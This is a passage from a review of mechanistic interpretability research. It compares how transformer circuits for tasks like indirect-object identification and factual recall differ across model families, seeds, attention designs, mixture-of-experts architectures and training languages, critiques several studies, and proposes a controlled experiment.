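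Two other studies come close. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed six seeds of each of three architectures through training but focused on the models' behaviour, according to Bali and colleagues. Wang, Ge and colleagues used the same measure to compare Pythia with a second Pythia seed and with Mamba, but applied it to features, not circuits.

None of these studies extracted the same task's circuit from several seeds of one language model, so we don't have a full baseline for how much circuits vary within a family. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, comes from a single training run. Without circuits from other seeds, we can't tell how much of its difference from the Pythia circuit is due to family.

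## Whether attention design, training data or size explains the differences

If circuits differ more between model families than between seeds, some difference between the families must be responsible, and which one it is affects what researchers can reuse. If attention design shapes circuits, a circuit found in one model should be a good guide to other models with the same design, whichever developer released them. If training data shapes them, similar training data matters more than a shared design. Size complicates both explanations, because models from different families rarely have the same number of parameters.

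### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

GPT-2 and Pythia use multi-head attention, the standard design, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head. This saves memory because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

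The output of head i in the two designs is:

multi-head: softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

grouped-query: softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i / r⌋

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query vector, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. r is the number of heads in each group, and g is i divided by r, rounded down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head, and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

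Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates circuits. Information that a multi-head model could spread over six sets of values has to pass through one. But the six heads can still attend to different words and write different things about them, because their queries and output weights remain separate. Sharing makes a key-value head an effective place to cut a circuit, but it doesn't necessarily make the circuit smaller.

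### Concentration in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, induction over random tokens, and factual recall (prompts such as "The capital of France is"). For each task, he removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. He tested factual recall twice, once on the facts each model knew and once on the facts all three models in its family knew.

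| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts all three knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is the number of removals needed. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its entry for that task means little. In every other row, Qwen2.5 needed fewer removals than Pythia. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts concentration better than size does.

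However, each removal disables one head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to the paper's appendix, it disables every head that shares the key-value head, which is half the layer. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore disable up to 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. If we count key-value heads instead, six is 11% of the 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while 22 is 6% of the 384 in Pythia-1.4B. On either count, the induction results no longer show that Qwen's circuit is more concentrated.

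The factual-recall result holds up better. One key-value head is 2% of those in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 50 heads are 13% of those in Pythia-1.4B. However, Venkatesh prompted Pythia with sentences to complete and Qwen with questions to answer. A fair comparison would use the same prompts for both families and remove either Qwen's heads one at a time or Pythia's in groups of six.

The IOI result is also weak because Pythia-1.4B started with a logit difference of only 0.41, which makes the right name about 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 80% of such a small preference doesn't tell us much about how the model performs the task when it succeeds.

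Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits are more stable, because the same heads mattered for both sets of facts, while Pythia's top heads changed. But Qwen's two sets were much more alike. The 230 facts that all three Qwen models knew made up 70–86% of what each one knew. The 84 facts that all the Pythia models knew made up only 24% of what Pythia-6.9B knew, but 92% of what Pythia-160M knew, and Pythia-160M's count was the same on both sets. The difference in stability may therefore come from the facts rather than the attention design.

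### A change with size inside Qwen2.5

In Qwen2.5, the most important head changes location between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For factual recall, the top head is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model and in layer 0 of the 1.5B and 7B models. Disabling attention in layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. The top IOI head also moved from layer 23 to layer 0. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, meaning that the circuit reorganises abruptly above some critical size.

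With only three sizes, we can't tell whether the change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters is abrupt or gradual. The paper is also inconsistent about what changed. Its text reports that the 0.5B model needed eight removals on factual recall, but its table lists one. If the table is right, the circuit moved but did not become more concentrated. The paper also reports the same accuracy losses for disabling one key-value head as for disabling the whole layer.

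Damage to layer 0 is hard to interpret because every later layer depends on how that layer processes the incoming tokens. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that removing five random heads from layer 0 of OLMo 1B, a model from a different family, cut accuracy on successor sequences by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule out the same kind of general damage in Qwen.

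The rankings make general damage more plausible. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0.6 ranks first for both IOI and factual recall, although the tasks have little in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks, 0.1 and 0.0, share a key-value head. The model may need this key-value head for almost any prompt. A useful control would be to disable the other key-value heads in layer 0 and test a third, unrelated task.

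Even with better controls, the comparison with Pythia could not isolate the effect of attention design, because Qwen2.5 is a newer family with a different tokenizer, training recipe and training data. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that settling the question would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The number-comparison results also count against a simple rule linking grouped-query attention to the differences, since Gemma 2 uses it too, yet its top three heads had low and nearly equal scores.

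### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B are more alike than Pythia and Qwen. Both have a Llama-style architecture and were trained on a similar collection of web text, DCLM. The main difference is that OLMo is dense, so every token passes through the same MLP block in each layer, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which routes each token through 8 of 64 smaller blocks. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared the two with Pythia 1B, a dense model with a different design and different training data. All the prompts used words that were single tokens in all three models, which removed one possible effect of the tokenizers.

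The study selected sets of heads by their attention pattern, such as those that attend to the previous token. It then replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, it did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The fourth task, variable binding, used prompts of the form "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Ann lives in". The table shows the set the study treats as most important in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

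| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor sequences | Successor-type heads, −38 | Successor-type heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Mostly induction heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

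Previous-token heads rank first for OLMoE on three of the four tasks. The study therefore suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on these heads, perhaps because sparse routing requires a stable way to move information between positions.

The comparison with OLMo supports this idea less than the count of three suggests. On variable binding, previous-token heads were also the most important set in OLMo, which has no experts. On greater-than, OLMoE lost 6.0 points without its previous-token heads and 4.6 without the heads that attend to the start year, but the order reverses if we measure the logit difference instead. That leaves successor sequences, where OLMo's large drop came from removing heads in layer 0. Removing random heads in that layer caused much of the same drop.

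Ranking sets of heads by the damage from removing them can also make similar circuits look different. The name movers in Pythia 1B looked unimportant until the S-inhibition heads were removed too. Removing the name movers alone raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53. Removing both also changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. All three models could contain similar sets of heads and differ mainly in which ones have backups.

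The study used one training run of each model. Its author had earlier trained a small model from six seeds and found that different heads became induction heads depending on the seed. It is unknown whether the most important type of head also varies by seed at a billion parameters, so the differences in the table could be partly due to chance. The study suggests training a mixture-of-experts model on Pythia's data, the Pile. If previous-token heads came first in that model too, the architecture would explain the differences better than the data.

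### Models trained on English and Chinese

A more precise test of the effect of training data would keep the architecture fixed and change the data. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) came close to this by comparing GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. They translated the IOI task into Chinese and used path patching to find the circuit in each model.

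GPT-2 and CPM both had duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, which passed information in the same order. The heads were in different places, with name movers at 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 and at 8.9, 9.10 and 11.7 in CPM. Since the models were trained on text in different languages, this is good evidence that the main steps of the IOI circuit do not depend on a particular dataset.

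The models did differ in one role. GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has a copy-suppression head that helps with the task. Tigges and colleagues found the same contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia, whose different architectures might have explained it. GPT-2 and CPM have the same architecture, but the difference could come from their training data or seeds. It could also come from the training method, because CPM-distilled was trained partly to imitate a larger model. CPM was also worse at the task, ranking the right name higher in 84.5% of cases compared with 99.5% for GPT-2.

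Zhang and colleagues also examined BLOOM-560M, a single multilingual model. They measured how often each head was important on English and Chinese IOI prompts, and the frequencies for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between English IOI and an unrelated English task was 0.48. Which heads were important therefore depended more on the task than on the language, although the 0.48 correlation shows that many heads are active whatever the task.

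Where the languages require different operations, the circuits differ too. The team gave Qwen2-0.5B prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which an English speaker completes with "walked". The Chinese verb does not change. Heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages, but two heads that favour past-tense forms were mainly active in English. Disabling the last few MLP blocks reduced the share of English prompts on which the past tense beat the present from 97% to 47%. In Chinese, the right verb was the top answer about 25% of the time before and 24% after. Since the model was already poor at the Chinese task, this is only moderate evidence that Chinese doesn't need those blocks.

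These results suggest that training data affects circuits mainly through what the task requires. But BLOOM and Qwen each learned both languages in one training run, so comparing prompts within them tests the effect of the input, not of different training data. Only the comparison of GPT-2 and CPM bears directly on training data, and it involves just one model per language.

### Two code models and two programming languages

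*What, Where, and How* tests two code models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, on both Python and Rust. If a property differs between the languages but not between the models, it must depend on the language, and the same reasoning identifies properties that depend on the model.

Three patterns emerged:

- **Which concepts get their own circuitry** was similar in the two models, with the rank correlations of about 0.65 reported earlier.
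- **How much circuitry** was specific to a concept depended on the language. The share was 2.9 times as high for Rust as for Python in Qwen, and 2.1 times as high in DeepSeek.
- **Where the circuitry was** depended on the model. It was most concept-specific around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 layers, and around layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32, in both languages.

The study also checked whether a model uses the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. It compared seven pairs, such as loops with loops and imports with imports. On average, the two languages shared 39% of neurons in DeepSeek and 20% in Qwen. The order of the pairs was similar in both models, with loops sharing the most neurons and function definitions the fewest. The rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.79, although seven pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

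The difference in the amount of sharing may come from the activation cutoff rather than from how DeepSeek organises code. In both models, the study counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.5 in absolute value. If one model's activations are larger overall, more of its neurons pass the cutoff, and they could overlap more by chance. Repeating the comparison with the same proportion of neurons active in each model would help test this.

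The causal evidence is also limited to Qwen and Python. The study disabled the neurons specific to a concept and checked whether this hurt performance more on prompts containing the concept than on prompts that only mentioned its keyword. Of the seven concepts with reported results, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed. The study acknowledges that its design can't show why the models differ, because its "model" variable combines architecture, training data, training process and seed.

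### One search method in six families

Differences in method can also be mistaken for differences between families. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by running one search method with the same settings on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models, using the CircuitKIT toolkit. This produced the twelve circuits for IOI and greater-than described earlier.

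Repeating the search on new samples of prompts produced circuits with an average Jaccard index between 0.80 and 0.92 for the same model and task. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit kept 70% of the model's components, and two random selections of that size have an expected index of about 0.54.

Each circuit also performed better than random circuits of the same size. In five cases, the advantage ranged from 1.2 times for Gemma on IOI to 7.2 times for Llama on the same task. In the other seven, the random circuits scored zero or below, so a ratio would not be meaningful.

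The run included Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarly sized models that Venkatesh compared. Their stability was nearly the same: Pythia scored 0.90 on IOI and 0.87 on greater-than, and Qwen scored 0.86 and 0.88. These results don't directly contradict his claim, because he varied the difficulty of the facts and not the sample of prompts. But they don't show that grouped-query circuits are generally more stable.

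Seth and colleagues found that the method works in six families, which is necessary for comparing their circuits. They did not match components between families or measure how much the circuits of any two families have in common, and they used only one training run per model.

A rough check using activation similarity suggests that attention design explains little of the gap between model families. In an informal test of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, average similarity was 0.61 between two Llama models, 0.10 to 0.11 between models from different families that both use grouped-query attention, and 0.05 between Llama and Pythia. The test covered only five pairs of models and compared activations, not circuits.

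### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out which factor is responsible, researchers would have to train models that differ in one factor at a time. They could start with a model the size of Pythia-160M, which can already do IOI, and train variants that each change one thing:

- grouped-query attention in place of multi-head attention
- another MLP design
- another tokenizer
- another training dataset
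- a larger size

With five seeds for the original and each variant, this would require 30 training runs. Bali and colleagues trained far more small transformers than that, so the number is realistic at this scale. The effect of a factor would then be:

effect = average difference between the two versions − average difference between seeds of one version

Some changes are hard to isolate because they alter something else too. Grouped-query attention has fewer weights than standard multi-head attention, so researchers would have to either accept a smaller model or widen another part of it. Training both versions would show whether the choice matters. A new tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens, so the models could train on equal amounts of text or equal numbers of tokens, but not both.

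The factors may also interact. For example, grouped-query attention might concentrate circuits only in models trained on certain data, and changing one factor at a time would miss this. Testing every combination of five factors with two options each would take 32 versions, or 160 runs with five seeds per version.

A comparison should use the same extraction method, prompts and circuit size for every model, with at least three extractions from each. It should also remove heads in the same way throughout, which in a grouped-query model means replacing the output of individual heads and leaving the shared values intact.

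A functional test would show whether the structural differences matter. For IOI, researchers could add a second mention of the recipient's name to the prompt, which exposed a weakness in GPT-2 small. This test works on every variant because it doesn't require matching components between models. If models with different circuits show the same weakness, the differences may be details of implementation, but a structural difference that predicts which models fail is more likely to be a difference in mechanism.

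Some existing models cover parts of this design:

| Models | What varies | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 410M | Size | Nine seeds of each size in Trott's study |
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | Architecture | Two Pythia seeds, one Mamba |
| OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B | Dense or mixture of experts | One each |
| GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled | Training language, tokenizer and training method | One each |
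| Bali and colleagues' small transformers | Layers, heads, MLP blocks and optimiser | 50 seeds for most setups |
| Michaelov and colleagues' models | Architecture | Six seeds of each of three architectures |

Pythia comes closest to isolating the effect of size, and the models that Michaelov and colleagues studied come closest to isolating the effect of architecture. Researchers could extract IOI circuits from both sets without training new models, provided the models can do the task. Neither set would test grouped-query attention, which would require training a new version of a model such as Pythia-160M. It would take less compute to merge the key and value heads of an existing Pythia model and continue its training, as the paper that introduced grouped-query attention did with other models. This would show whether sharing keys and values concentrates a circuit that has already formed, but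 not whether a model trained with grouped-query attention from the beginning would learn a different circuit.
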